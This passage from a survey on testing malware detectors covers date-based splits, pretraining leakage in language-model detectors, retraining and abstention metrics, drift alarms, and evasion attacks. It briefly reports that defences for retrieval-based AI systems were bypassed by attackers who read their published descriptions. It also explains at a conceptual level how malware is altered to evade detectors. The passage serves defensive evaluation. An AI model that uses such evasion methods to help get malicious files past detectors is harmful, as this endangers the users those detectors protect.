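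A constant delay could explain low similarity and would do little harm, so Chow and colleagues also let one timeline stretch and shift to fit the other. Even then, the mismatch between VirusTotal and Google Play dates was 81% to 100% of the mismatch for randomly assigned dates. For crawl dates, it was 61% to 90%. They conclude that neither date can stand in for the publication date. This is clearly right for VirusTotal dates, but crawl dates, though rough, are noticeably better than chance and may be the best choice for stores that do not publish upload dates.

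Windows has no central store, so people testing Windows detectors cannot follow this advice. *EXE-Bench* would have used VirusTotal dates, but only a third of its 43,504 later files were on VirusTotal. Of those, 45% had a first submission date later than the day the dataset's creator already had the file. The benchmark instead used the build dates stored in the files and left out impossible ones, such as dates in the future. Malware writers forge these dates, so some files are surely in the wrong period. The damage is limited because the training files come from a collection that closed years before the later files were gathered. A false date can move a file from one test period to another, but it cannot put a file from 2022 into the training set.

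Joyce and colleagues avoided the problem when they built EMBER2024 by collecting files in the week when VirusTotal first received them. A file's first submission date shows when a defender who watches VirusTotal could first have had the file, though not when the malware first appeared. For a detector trained on VirusTotal data, the submission date is the one that matters for C1. Researchers using an older collection can discard impossible dates, then split the files by each available type of date in turn and report whether the result changes.

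### Lucky splits

Even with reliable dates, the choice of cut-off year affects the score. A detector may happen to train on an unusually varied year, or the following year may bring little new malware. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. To measure it, they trained each detector on one year and calculated its AUT for F1 over the next, then moved both windows forward by a year. These are the results for four of the detectors on Transcendent:

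| Detector | Train 2014, test 2015 | Train 2015, test 2016 | Train 2016, test 2017 | Train 2017, test 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Testing only on 2018 would make MalScan look like the best of these detectors, but it was the worst on 2015 and 2016, and its 2016 AUT was little more than half of DREBIN's. HCC, the fifth detector, matched DREBIN's mean and standard deviation. On APIGraph, the choice of year mattered less for HCC, DREBIN and DeepDrebin, which had standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.03, but MalScan and RAMDA still had standard deviations of 0.09.

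The last two columns make up A-AUT (average AUT), the measure that Chow and colleagues propose. The tester cuts the dataset into successive training windows of length *n*_T, trains a detector on each, tests it on the window of length *n*_E that follows, and reports the mean and standard deviation of the AUT values. With a dataset of length *D* and test windows at least as long as the training windows, the number of splits is (*D* − *n*_E) / *n*_T, rounded down. For example, five years of apps and one-year windows give (60 − 12) / 12 = 4 splits.

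The standard deviation shows how much a detector's score varies from year to year, which matters to anyone relying on it. It doesn't reliably show whether one detector is better than another, because some years are hard for all of them. For example, DREBIN and DeepDrebin both did worst on 2017. Their means differ by only 0.02, far less than either standard deviation, yet DREBIN was ahead in three of the four years. Chow and colleagues ask for the yearly values whenever two means are close, and these are more informative than the summary.

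A-AUT with one-year windows also describes a different way of using a detector from the 48-month test. It applies to a company that trains a new detector every year, while the 48-month test applies to a company that trains one and never updates it. The Transcendent dataset is the same size and covers the same years as the apps that Kan and colleagues tested, so the two are evidently the same collection. On it, DREBIN has an average AUT of 0.72 over one-year tests and an AUT of 0.50 over four years without an update.

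### How much each period should count

AUT gives every month nearly the same weight, whether it contains 10,000 files or 50. *EXE-Bench* rejects it for that reason and weights the F1 of each period by its number of files:

*T* = Σ (files in period *i* / all files) × F1 in period *i*

Suppose a detector has an F1 of 0.9 in a period with 1,000 files and 0.5 in a period with 100. AUT gives (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70. Weighting each period by its number of files gives (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100) / 1,100 = 0.86.

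Someone who wants to know how well the detector works in a typical month, or how long it stays usable, needs the 0.70, because a bad month matters to the people the detector protects even if the dataset has few files from it. The 0.86 suits someone who wants to know how well the detector handles a typical file, provided that the number of files in each period reflects how many the detector would really receive.

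Research datasets seldom meet that condition. Transcendent fixed the number of apps per month for its last two years, and APIGraph has 500 malicious apps in every month, so the researchers set those counts. In *EXE-Bench*, 18,864 of the 43,504 files (43%) are from the first four months of 2022, just before the collection closed, probably because the collector gathered mostly recent files. A detector's score over the full three years and four months therefore depends heavily on how it did in the last four months.

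The objection to AUT is still fair, because months with few files make it noisy. A month with 100 files and 10% malware contains ten malicious files, so catching one more raises recall by ten percentage points. Transcendent has only 75 apps from December 2016. When Chow and colleagues left that month out, the AUT of HCC trained on apps from 2014 rose from 0.46 to 0.49. A tester can avoid most of this noise by merging months with few files into longer periods before calculating AUT.

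Weighting each period's F1 by its file count also doesn't give the F1 for all the files together, because F1 is a ratio and an average of ratios generally doesn't equal the ratio of the totals. The simplest remedy is to publish the true positives, false positives and false negatives for each period, so that readers can calculate either average, the overall F1, or precision at another malware share.

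### Detectors that have already read about the test malware

Splitting the files by date is no longer enough if the detector contains a pretrained language model, because that model has already learned from a vast collection of web text and code. Security companies publish reports on new malware that list its file fingerprints, server addresses and techniques. A model that learned from such a report in 2024 may recognise malware from 2023 from memory instead of by analysing the file, even if the tester trained the rest of the detector only on files from 2022. C1 has to cover the pretraining data too, so every test file must be newer than the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end.

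Evertz and colleagues found that 47 of the 72 papers in their review contained data leakage or were likely to. For 27 of the 47, the evidence was indirect, such as test data that had been public before the model's training data were gathered. Most companies do not disclose their models' training data, so outsiders usually cannot prove or rule out an overlap with the test data. Many papers also omit the information needed to check the dates. In 53 of the 72, the reviewers could not tell exactly which version of a model the researchers had used throughout, and two versions sold under the same name can have different training cutoffs.

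Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by adding test data to the small, task-specific dataset on which they trained language models to find security holes in source code. Leaking 20% of the test data raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. This leakage came late in training. A test file that appeared once in pretraining, among billions of other documents, may affect the model less, so these figures do not transfer directly to malware detection.

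*Trident* (2026) tests directly for leakage from pretraining. Its system uses a language model from Google's Gemini 3 series to write detection rules from reports of what programs do when they run. The researchers first tested it on BODMAS, an older public collection of Windows malware that may have been in the model's pretraining data. They then gathered reports on 4,896 malicious Windows programs first seen in 2026, at least a year after the model's January 2025 cutoff. They used 4,307 to generate the rules, the same number as in the BODMAS experiment, and the other 589 to test them. Performance was comparable, and the researchers conclude that leakage does not explain why their system works.

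The experiment is good evidence that the system did not depend on having memorised particular malicious files. With 589 test files and a recall of around 90%, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 2.4 percentage points either way, so a modest gain from leakage could go unnoticed. The malware from 2026 could also be easier to catch than the malware in BODMAS, which would hide a drop in recall. The researchers filtered their rules with the same benign files as before, so any advantage from having seen those files in pretraining remains. Using older benign files with newer malware also breaks C2.

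Testing a second detector without pretraining would help to separate the effect of leakage from the difficulty of detecting newer malware. The tester runs both detectors on malware from before and after the cutoff. Suppose the language model's recall falls from 95% to 85% and a plain tree model's falls from 93% to 91%. The newer files are then only slightly harder to detect, and the other eight points of the language model's loss may come from leakage. But the pretrained model could also be worse at detecting unfamiliar malware.

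A detector can fairly use knowledge from before its model's cutoff. If the training data of a model released in 2025 described a malware family from 2023, the detector can use that information to recognize the family's new members in 2026, as an analyst would. The score is misleading only when the test files are older than the cutoff, because the detector then has information that it will lack for the malware it meets in use. Each new model has a later cutoff, so a test set that was recent enough for one model may be too old for the next, and testers will have to keep collecting new files.

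## Testing a detector that is updated after release

Most of the tests so far used a detector that was trained once and then not updated for years. In practice, companies retrain their detectors as new files arrive. To find out how well a regularly updated detector would perform, a tester has to reproduce the retraining as well as the arrival of new files.

### The monthly cycle

The usual test goes through a dated collection one month at a time:

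1. Train the detector on an initial period with full labels, often a year.
2. Run it on every file from the next month and record its scores and verdicts.
3. Choose files from that month for analysts to label, up to the label budget, which is the number of files they can label per month.
4. Wait for the labels.
5. Add the labelled files to the training data and retrain.
6. Go back to step 2 with the following month.

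Only the verdicts from step 2 count as results, because the detector has not yet trained on those files. A paper that uses this cycle has to report four choices: the budget, the rule for selecting files, the delay before labels arrive, and how it scores the files that go to analysts.

A labeling budget given as a percentage of new files can require more labels than a company can produce. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand, or about 2,400 a month. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) tests budgets from 1% to 10% of the new files. Its Windows data, from EMBER, average about 62,500 files a month, so the 1% budget is a realistic 625 or so labels a month, but the 10% budget is about 6,250, more than twice what that company could manage.

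The study compared eight rules for choosing which files to label with two extremes, never retraining and labelling every file. The table gives average recall at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% for a linear detector on Android apps and a random forest (many decision trees that vote) on Windows files. Entropy sampling picks the files the detector is least certain about. BADGE picks uncertain files that also differ from one another.

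| Files labelled | Android, 1% budget | Android, 10% budget | Windows, 1% budget | Windows, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no retraining) | 74.9% | 74.9% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Random choice | 72.9% | 76.6% | 67.0% | 79.0% |
| Entropy sampling | 76.0% | 82.3% | 59.4% | 85.5% |
| BADGE | 78.6% | 83.5% | 69.0% | 84.8% |
| All | 82.2% | 82.2% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

With a labelling budget of 10%, a good selection rule did about as well as labelling everything. With 1%, entropy sampling on Windows files did worse than picking files at random, and random picking on Android did worse than not retraining at all. The best selection rule can therefore depend on the budget, and every comparison should include random selection. The Android figures are slightly doubtful because the paper gives overlapping dates for the training apps (2017 to 2021) and the test apps (January 2020 to June 2022). Unless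 the dates are a mistake, the overlap breaks rule C1.

### Labels that arrive late

Many tests skip step 4 and give the detector its labels immediately. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) measured the effect of a related shortcut, training on labels that are newer than the test files. The newer labels inflated measured recall from 72% to 91% at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

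Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, simulated the delay itself. They sorted the DREBIN apps by date, cut them into 250 "epochs" of 500 apps, and retrained a random forest whenever a monitor found that its errors had increased. Recall counts a missed file once, however long it goes undetected, so they proposed a measure called exposure:

exposure = Σ (malicious files still undetected in epoch *d*), summed over all epochs *d* so far

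A file adds one to the exposure for each epoch that the detector misses it. In the simulation, each further ten epochs of label delay raised exposure by about 50,000, on a scale where detecting nothing gives about 750,000. With a delay of 81 epochs, a third of the stream, exposure was 50% higher than with immediate labels. With longer delays, retraining brought no benefit.

A shortage of analysts also causes delay. When analysts could label only half of the apps in each epoch and the rest waited in a queue, exposure was about as high as with a delay of 51 epochs. Sending them only the apps on which the detector was least confident shortened the queue but could leave the detector with too little to learn from. With a 60% confidence cutoff, for example, only about five apps per epoch qualified, and exposure was 73% above the ideal case.

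These numbers are hard to apply to other tests. Botacin and Gomes describe exposure as growing exponentially, but if the detector misses a steady number of new malicious files in each epoch, exposure grows with the square of the number of epochs. A file missed from the first epoch onwards can add 250 to exposure, compared with one for a file first missed in the last epoch. Early mistakes therefore contribute most, and exposure is comparable only between streams of the same length. An epoch also has no fixed length in days. Botacin and Gomes cite studies in which antivirus companies accepted a week's delay and half of the engines took around 19 days to respond. With a delay of 19 days, a company that retrains on 1 February has no labels for files that arrived after about 12 January.

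A detector can be trained on pseudo-labels, which a classifier assigns, until the true labels arrive. Botacin and Gomes used a second classifier to assign them, trained on more goodware than the first. When the queue handled only ten apps per epoch, pseudo-labels cut exposure from 172% of the ideal case to 143%. They raised exposure from 100% to 111% when the queue had no limit.

Minnei and colleagues got a worse result when they retrained a detector only on its own confident verdicts, or pseudo-labels. On Windows files, recall was 52.3% or less, compared with 56.6% without retraining. This is compatible with the first experiment, in which correct labels eventually replaced the pseudo-labels. In Minnei and colleagues' experiment, nothing corrected the detector's mistakes, and retraining reinforced them. Pseudo-labels did help when analysts also labelled 1% or 2% of the files.

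### Abstention and how to score it

A detector can abstain on a file, sending it to an analyst instead of guessing. The same uncertainty score is often used to choose files for abstention and for retraining, but abstention is meant to catch mistakes before they reach users, and a file can be very informative for training even if the detector classifies it correctly.

The score of a detector that abstains depends heavily on how the tester treats the apps it sends to analysts. In a hypothetical month with 500 malicious apps, a detector catches 300, misses 200 and raises 100 false alarms. It then sends its 400 least certain apps to analysts, including 60 of the correct detections, 80 of the missed malicious apps, 40 of the false alarms and 220 benign apps that it had judged correctly.

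| What the tester scores | Caught | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the detector's own verdicts | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Only the files it decided | 240 | 120 | 60 | 0.73 |
| All files, with analysts assumed right | 380 | 120 | 60 | 0.81 |

The third figure measures the detector and the analysts together, so it is misleading without the number of files the analysts handled. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore report the score with the number of files labelled for retraining and the number the detector left undecided, which they call the quarantine cost.

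### Four ways to measure uncertainty

The simplest measure uses the detector's ordinary output, which is the probability a neural network assigns to its verdict or, for a linear detector such as DREBIN, the file's distance from the decision boundary. However, a network can assign a high probability to a wrong verdict on a file unlike anything in its training data. Three better-known methods are meant to measure directly how unfamiliar a file is.

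Transcend and Transcendent use conformal scores, which compare a new file with labelled calibration files that the detector did not train on. Each file gets a "nonconformity" value that measures how badly it fits its class. A new file's credibility is the share of calibration files in the predicted class that fit as badly or worse. If the detector calls a file malicious and only 20 of 1,000 malicious calibration files fit as badly or worse, its credibility is 0.02. The later Transcendent sets separate cutoffs for rejecting malicious and benign verdicts. In its paper's experiments, these cutoffs maximised F1 on the accepted files while rejecting fewer than 15% of files.

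**CADE** trains a network to place files of the same class close together, then finds the centre of each class. A new file's score is its distance from the nearest centre, adjusted for how spread out that class is. If the training files in a class lie at a median distance of 4 from the centre and typically deviate from that by 1.5, a file at distance 10 scores (10 − 4) / 1.5 = 4. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) extends this method to sorting Windows malware into families, and allows several centres per family because variants of one family can differ considerably.

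**HCC** also trains a network on distances between files. It uses a contrastive loss, which is higher when similar files are far apart or different ones are close together. A new file's true label is unknown, so HCC treats the predicted label as correct and computes the average loss between the new file and its nearest training files. A file predicted benign whose nearest training files are malicious gets a high loss and goes to the analysts.

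Researchers usually judge methods for choosing which files to label by the detector's recall or F1 after retraining. *HYDRA* (2026), a successor to HCC that adds information about how an app's functions call each other, missed 37.6% of the malware in one test with a budget of 100 labels, while HCC missed 38.9%. That comparison does not show whether HYDRA did better because it chose better files to label or because its network learns more from any set of files.

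### AURORA: is the detector wrong where it is unsure?

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2026), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, test the uncertainty scores themselves. Their framework, AURORA, first appeared in 2025, and they have since expanded it. It starts from the **risk-coverage curve**. The tester ranks a month's files from the most to the least confident verdict. Coverage is the fraction of files accepted, starting from the top, and risk is the error rate among those. Here are five files, of which the detector gets two wrong:

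| Rank by confidence | Verdict | Coverage | Risk | Risk if both errors came last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 20% | 0/1 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | wrong | 40% | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 60% | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | right | 80% | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 5 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Average | | | 0.297 | 0.130 |

The average risk is the area under the curve, AURC. Even a perfect ranking, which puts every error last, has some area, so the tester subtracts it. The remainder is the excess area, **E-AURC**, here 0.297 − 0.130 = 0.167, and lower is better. If the first error moved from second place to third, E-AURC would fall to 0.067. Confident errors raise E-AURC the most because they stay among the accepted files even when the detector abstains often. E-AURC still depends partly on the number of errors, so Herzog and colleagues read it together with F1.

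Their main test uses an extended version of the Google Play dataset that Chow and colleagues built. It has 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, labelled as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged them. The researchers trained ten classifiers on the 2021 apps, then ran them through the monthly cycle with 400 new labels a month. They used the first half of 2022 only to set the first abstention threshold, so the results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Some classifiers had more than one uncertainty score, and the researchers also wrapped Transcendent around DREBIN and DeepDrebin, which made 16 combinations. They ran each one five times.

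At the start of each month, they set the abstention threshold so that it would have sent an average of 400 files a month to analysts over the previous six months. These are eight of the 16 combinations, with F1 in percent:

| Classifier and uncertainty score | F1 | E-AURC × 100 | Errors among the 400 least certain files | F1 on accepted files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, own probability | 43.5 | 5.41 | 30.6% | 43.6 |
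| RAMDA, own probability | 41.5 | 6.15 | 30.1% | 34.2 |
| HCC, own probability | 39.1 | 5.36 | 27.4% | 25.8 |
| HCC, contrastive loss | 39.1 | 7.12 | 17.2% | 43.2 |
| DeepDrebin, own probability | 38.5 | 4.53 | 30.3% | 31.1 |
| DeepDrebin, Transcendent | 38.4 | 4.70 | 26.7% | 45.4 |
| CADE, own probability | 38.3 | 7.04 | 21.4% | 2.7 |
| CADE, distance to centre | 38.3 | 8.20 | 18.0% | 42.5 |

DRMD, which uses reinforcement learning, had the highest F1, but DeepDrebin had the lowest E-AURC, meaning it was best at ranking its predictions by how likely they were to be correct. With budgets of 50, 100 and 200 labels, DRMD always had the highest F1, while DeepDrebin, alone or with the Transcendent wrapper, had the best E-AURC. On the older APIGraph and Transcendent datasets, however, DeepDrebin, with or without the wrapper, led on both measures.

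All the uncertainty scores were weak at ranking files by how likely the detector was to be wrong. The 400 least certain files made up 11.7% of a month's apps on average, so 400 files picked at random would have contained about that share of the errors. The best score's 400 files contained 30.6% of the errors, and the rest were among files the detector seemed surer about. CADE's distance score did worst on the most certain verdicts. Of the 1% it rated most certain, 16.8% were wrong, about twice the error rate over all files. Many errors lay close to the class centres, where the method assumes there are few.

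**Abstention often lowered F1 on the files that remained.** When it was based on the classifiers' ordinary probabilities or distances from the decision boundary, nine of the ten lost F1, and DRMD gained only 0.1 points. F1 gives no credit for correctly passed goodware, so it falls when a detector withholds many of its correct detections along with its mistakes. Abstaining on CADE's own probability withheld nearly all of its detections. HCC's F1 fell by 13.3 points with one score and rose by 4.1 with the other, although the verdicts were the same. Part of that gap arises because the first score withheld 10.2% of the files and the second withheld 16.2%.

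F1 on accepted files can fall without users being less safe, since analysts may still catch the malware that the detector withheld. A lower F1 does mean that analysts are spending time confirming correct alarms. The total malware caught matters more to an organisation that blocks withheld files until an analyst has seen them, and F1 on accepted files doesn't measure it.

Every combination got worse over time despite monthly retraining, with F1 falling by 0.81 to 1.61 percentage points a month. Herzog and colleagues measured the trend as the median of the slopes between all pairs of months, so that one bad month has little effect. DRMD's F1 fell by 0.93 points a month, which adds up to about 27 points over the test. The number of apps per month fell from about 5,600 to 1,700, so 400 labels covered a growing share of them and should have helped more. The trends were much flatter on the older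 datasets, and most were upward on AndroZoo, so the steady decline was specific to the newer Google Play apps.

The uncertainty scores also became less reliable over time. The chance that HCC's contrastive loss ranked a wrong verdict as less certain than a right one fell from 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six, when random scores would give 0.5. On AndroZoo with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose while the same chance fell from 0.76 to 0.46. Someone who monitored only F1 would not have noticed that the detector's abstentions had become useless.

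Analysts would also have trouble planning their work. When CADE's own probability was used for referrals, they received 23.6% of all apps on average, twice the target. In a variant with 50 labels and a target of 400 referrals a month, the actual monthly number ranged from 33 to 2,216.

The main objection to AURORA has been that it covers only Android and compares few methods. The first version tested four methods on three datasets and concluded that DeepDrebin, a plain network, matched or beat more elaborate systems. The expanded version compares more methods, and that conclusion has changed because DRMD and RAMDA now have a higher F1. All ten classifiers still work on Android apps described by DREBIN's features, and Herzog and colleagues list other platforms as future work. Minnei and colleagues include Windows files in their experiments but don't test abstention, so their work doesn't fill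 this gap.

In the table, HCC ran without the malware family labels it normally trains on and with a different rule for choosing files to label, so its result does not show how well the published version performs. On AndroZoo, where it did use family labels, it had the highest F1 of the five methods at every budget. The simulated analysts also answered immediately and always agreed with the antivirus-based labels, so real delays and errors would probably lower the F1 scores further.

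### Scoring a drift alarm

Retraining every month costs money even when little has changed. Some systems retrain only when an alarm detects concept drift, a change over time in the files or in how they relate to their labels. The alarm needs its own test, and the first difficulty is deciding when it was right to go off.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compare ten alarm methods on data streams with known drift dates, none of them malware. They open a window of fixed length after each drift. The first alarm inside it is a true detection, later ones in the same window are repeated alarms, and any alarm outside a window is false. Three measures follow:

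- detection rate = true detections / drifts
- false alarm share = false alarms / (true detections + false alarms)
- normalised delay = average delay of the true detections / window length

One overall score for a drift detection method is detection rate × (1 − false alarm share) × (1 − normalised delay). Suppose a stream has four drifts and the window is 1,000 files. A method detects three of the drifts, after 100, 300 and 500 files, and also raises one false alarm and two repeated alarms for drifts it has already detected. If the tester ignores the repeated alarms, the score is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.39. If the tester counts them as false, the false alarm share doubles to 0.5 and the score drops to 0.26, so a paper has to state how it treats them. A method that always detects drift at the very end of the window scores zero, the same as one that never detects it.

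*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar window but counts false alarms relative to the number of files processed. That is more useful for planning, because a false alarm share of 25% could mean one unnecessary retraining a year or one a week. For gradual drifts, the paper measures delay from the start of the change, but the window continues past its end. The normalised delay can therefore exceed 1, although the paper gives 1 as the maximum.

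The classifier that a drift alarm monitors matters as much as the alarm. In a test by Iovine and colleagues, one method, DDM, scored 29.6 on an older measure when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier, the best of three methods. When it monitored a decision tree on the same data, it scored 1.1, the worst of the three. A malware tester should therefore run the alarm with the detector it will monitor in use. DDM works from the classifier's errors, so it cannot react before the labels arrive, and the test has to include that delay.

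Nobody knows exactly when real malware changed, so Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle real data and insert artificial changes at known points. This gives an exact time for each change but removes the natural order of the files. The alternative is to judge an alarm for such changes by how well the detector performs after retraining. Cerqueira and colleagues warn that this doesn't separate the quality of the alarm from the classifier's ability to adapt.

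*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares three retraining policies for a classifier that sorts malware into families. The classifier is never retrained, retrained at regular intervals, or retrained only after a drift alarm. The paper tests three kinds of alarm, none of which needs labels. One learns a boundary around typical files and reports drift when the ratio of files outside it to files inside it changes. All three came close to the accuracy of regular retraining with far fewer retrainings. The comparison doesn't include a schedule that retrains equally rarely but on fixed dates, so it can't show whether the alarms came at good moments or the regular schedule retrained more often than necessary.

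## Testing against attackers who try to evade detection

Files and malware families change over time regardless of the detector being tested. Some malware writers also alter a malicious program until the detector no longer flags it, then release it. Researchers call this an evasion attack. Testing on previously collected files cannot measure these attacks, because nobody made those files to evade the detector being tested. Testers have to attack the detector themselves, and the result depends heavily on the kind of attacker they simulate.

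### Stating the threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, the four parts used in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). In a malware test, the goal is usually to make a file that the detector flags pass as benign and still do its damage. The other three parts need more care to define.

An attacker may know the training data, the features and the learning algorithm. One who knows all three is called "white-box", and one who knows none is "black-box". Many black-box tests let the attacker submit files and see the detector's output, so the threat model has to specify how many queries are allowed and what form the output takes. A numerical score helps an attacker far more than a plain verdict, because it shows whether a change brought the file closer to evading detection. The realistic number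 of queries depends on the product. Someone who owns a copy of an antivirus program can keep testing files on a disconnected computer, while a company that runs its detector as an online service can notice a customer who submits 500 versions of one program.

Capabilities include the kinds of change the attacker may make, the permitted size of the change, and the condition that the file must still work. Two published tests filled in these items very differently:

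| | Pierazzi and colleagues, Android | *EXE-Bench*, Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Everything, including the detector's weights | Only the detector's answers |
| Queries | No limit, since the attacker has the detector | At most 500 per attack |
| Kind of change | Adding code, removing nothing | Overwriting or inserting content that does not affect what the program does |
| Check that the file works | Installing and starting the app on a simulated phone | Using only kinds of change that should preserve function |

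Counting altered files that no longer run makes an attack look more successful than it is. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files, the tester alters those 900, and 300 of the altered versions pass. If 120 of the 300 no longer run, only 180 are real evasions. Recall under attack is then 72%, and the attack's success rate is 20%. Counting the broken files would give 60% and 33%. It is worth publishing both recall under attack and the attack's success rate, because the success rate alone doesn't show how many files the detector missed before the attack.

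### Changing a feature vector and changing a program

Many studies change some of the numbers that describe a file, without touching the program itself, and check whether the detector's verdict changes. This is quick and needs no malware. In *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations*, Irawan and Atmajaya (2026) tested about 100,000 Android apps this way, allowing every feature to shift by up to 0.10. The F1 of their linear detectors fell by 68% to 84%.

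It is hard to know what that means for a real attacker. Where a feature records whether an app requests a certain permission, its value is 0 or 1, and no app has a value of 0.10. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out how the two kinds of change are related. They list four things that someone who attacks with real programs has to specify:

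- **Available transformations:** the kinds of change the attacker can make, for example adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics:** the behaviour that must survive, and the tests that check it.
- **Plausibility:** whether the result looks like an ordinary program to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the change survives ordinary clean-up steps, such as deleting code that never runs.

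A real change also tends to alter more features than the attacker intended. Suppose a linear detector has a threshold of 0.5 and a malicious app scores 0.7. If the attacker could add just one feature with a weight of −0.4, the score would fall to 0.3 and the app would pass. But in a real app, the code that carries this feature needs other code to work, and that code may have features that add 0.3. The score would then be 0.6, and the detector would still flag the app. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extras side-effect features. They can raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually cannot calculate them in advance.

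A successful attack on a feature vector does not prove that an evasive program exists. Pierazzi and colleagues prove, however, that an evasive program can exist only if a suitable feature vector does. This suggests that a detector is safe if it survives every feature change a real program could produce, but testers often allow far fewer changes.

Sec-SVM, the hardened version of DREBIN, can look more robust than it is if a test limits how many features an attacker may change. A detector that relies on a few features with large weights is easy to evade, as Arp and colleagues also note, so Sec-SVM limits the size of every weight. An attacker then has to change many more features, on average more than 50. An earlier Android attack was limited to 20 changes, and under that limit Sec-SVM would look very robust.

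Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both the original detector and Sec-SVM with working apps. They trained the detectors on two-thirds of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and kept the rest for testing. For both detectors, their method produced an evasive version of every detected app that its software could process. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, but the resulting apps were similar in size and complexity to those that evaded the original. The number of changed features was therefore a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

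Before any attack, Sec-SVM also caught only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (69%), while the original detector caught 5,330 (90%). Some of that gap may come from a stricter decision boundary, since the two detectors may have had different false positive rates.

The perfect evasion rate excludes apps on which the attack software crashed, and it applies to an attacker who knows everything about the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues also split their apps at random, which the section on dates warned against. They had good reason to, because with a split by date they could not have told whether an app passed because of the attack or because the detector was out of date. A tester who wants to measure both effects should first test them separately, and take the detector's ordinary recall from the split by date.

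Tests on feature vectors are still useful as an easy first step. If a test gives the attacker a lot of freedom to change features and still finds no way to evade the detector, building real programs is probably a waste of time. If it does find a way, the tester has to build real programs to learn whether the evasion works in practice.

### Why a defence has to face its own attack

When a developer adds a defence that stops a known attack, the result shows little more than that this attack no longer works. It doesn't show that the detector is robust, because the attack was designed for a detector without the defence, and a real attacker who runs into the defence will change methods.

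Research on image recognition shows that a defence can look strong only because it was tested with attacks that weren't adapted to it. Many attacks on image-recognition models use the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Some defences make the gradient useless, for example by adding steps that have none, so these attacks fail even though inputs that fool the model still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and got around seven of them with attacks adapted to this problem. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a similar study in which ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs all failed once the attacker targeted the statistic each one checked. The paper also reports the same pattern in defences for AI systems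 that look up documents before answering, where an attacker could get around a defence just by reading its published description.

To test a malware defence properly, the tester assumes that the attacker has read its description, identifies what the defence depends on, and designs an attack against that. Sec-SVM, for example, relied on forcing attackers to change many features, so the attack against it was designed to do so. Secrecy may help a company for a while, but a test that depends on it doesn't show how well the defence resists an attacker who knows how it works.

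An attack may also fail because it is poorly designed. A white-box attacker, who knows everything about the detector, can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if the white-box attack succeeds less often, something is wrong with it. If an attack with no limit on how much it can change a file still fails on most files, the tester should suspect the search method before concluding that the detector is robust.

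### Detection rate against the size of the change

One attack at one setting gives a single number, and a small change in the setting can produce a very different one. The usual remedy is a curve. The horizontal axis is the budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, and the vertical axis is the detection rate:

*DR*(ε) = malicious files still detected when the attacker may change up to ε bytes / all malicious files attacked

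At ε = 0 this is ordinary recall on the chosen files. It should never rise as ε grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still choose a small change. To get one score from the curve, *EXE-Bench* takes the area under it and divides by the largest budget:

*R* = (1 / ε_max) × ∫ *DR*(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

A score of 1 means the detector caught everything at every budget. *EXE-Bench* measures the size of a change by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one file into the other.

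The choice of ε_max, the largest budget, can change which detector scores higher. Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of unaltered malware. Detector A drops to 60% once the attacker may change 0.1 megabytes and stays there. Detector B holds at 95% up to 2.5 megabytes and then drops to 20%. With a largest budget of 5 megabytes, A scores 0.61 and B 0.58. With a largest budget of 2 megabytes, A scores 0.62 and B 0.95. A paper should print the curves, because the scores alone don't show when and how far each detector drops.

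There is also some doubt about what the horizontal axis means for malware. In image recognition, researchers limit the size of a change so that people won't notice it. Nobody looks at a program's bytes that way, and Carlini (2021), in slides on attacks against real systems, lists malware as a case where such limits don't matter. Adding a megabyte to a program takes an attacker almost no effort. I would read the left end of a curve as a sign of how brittle the detector is, and the right end as closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

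### EXE-Bench's attack test

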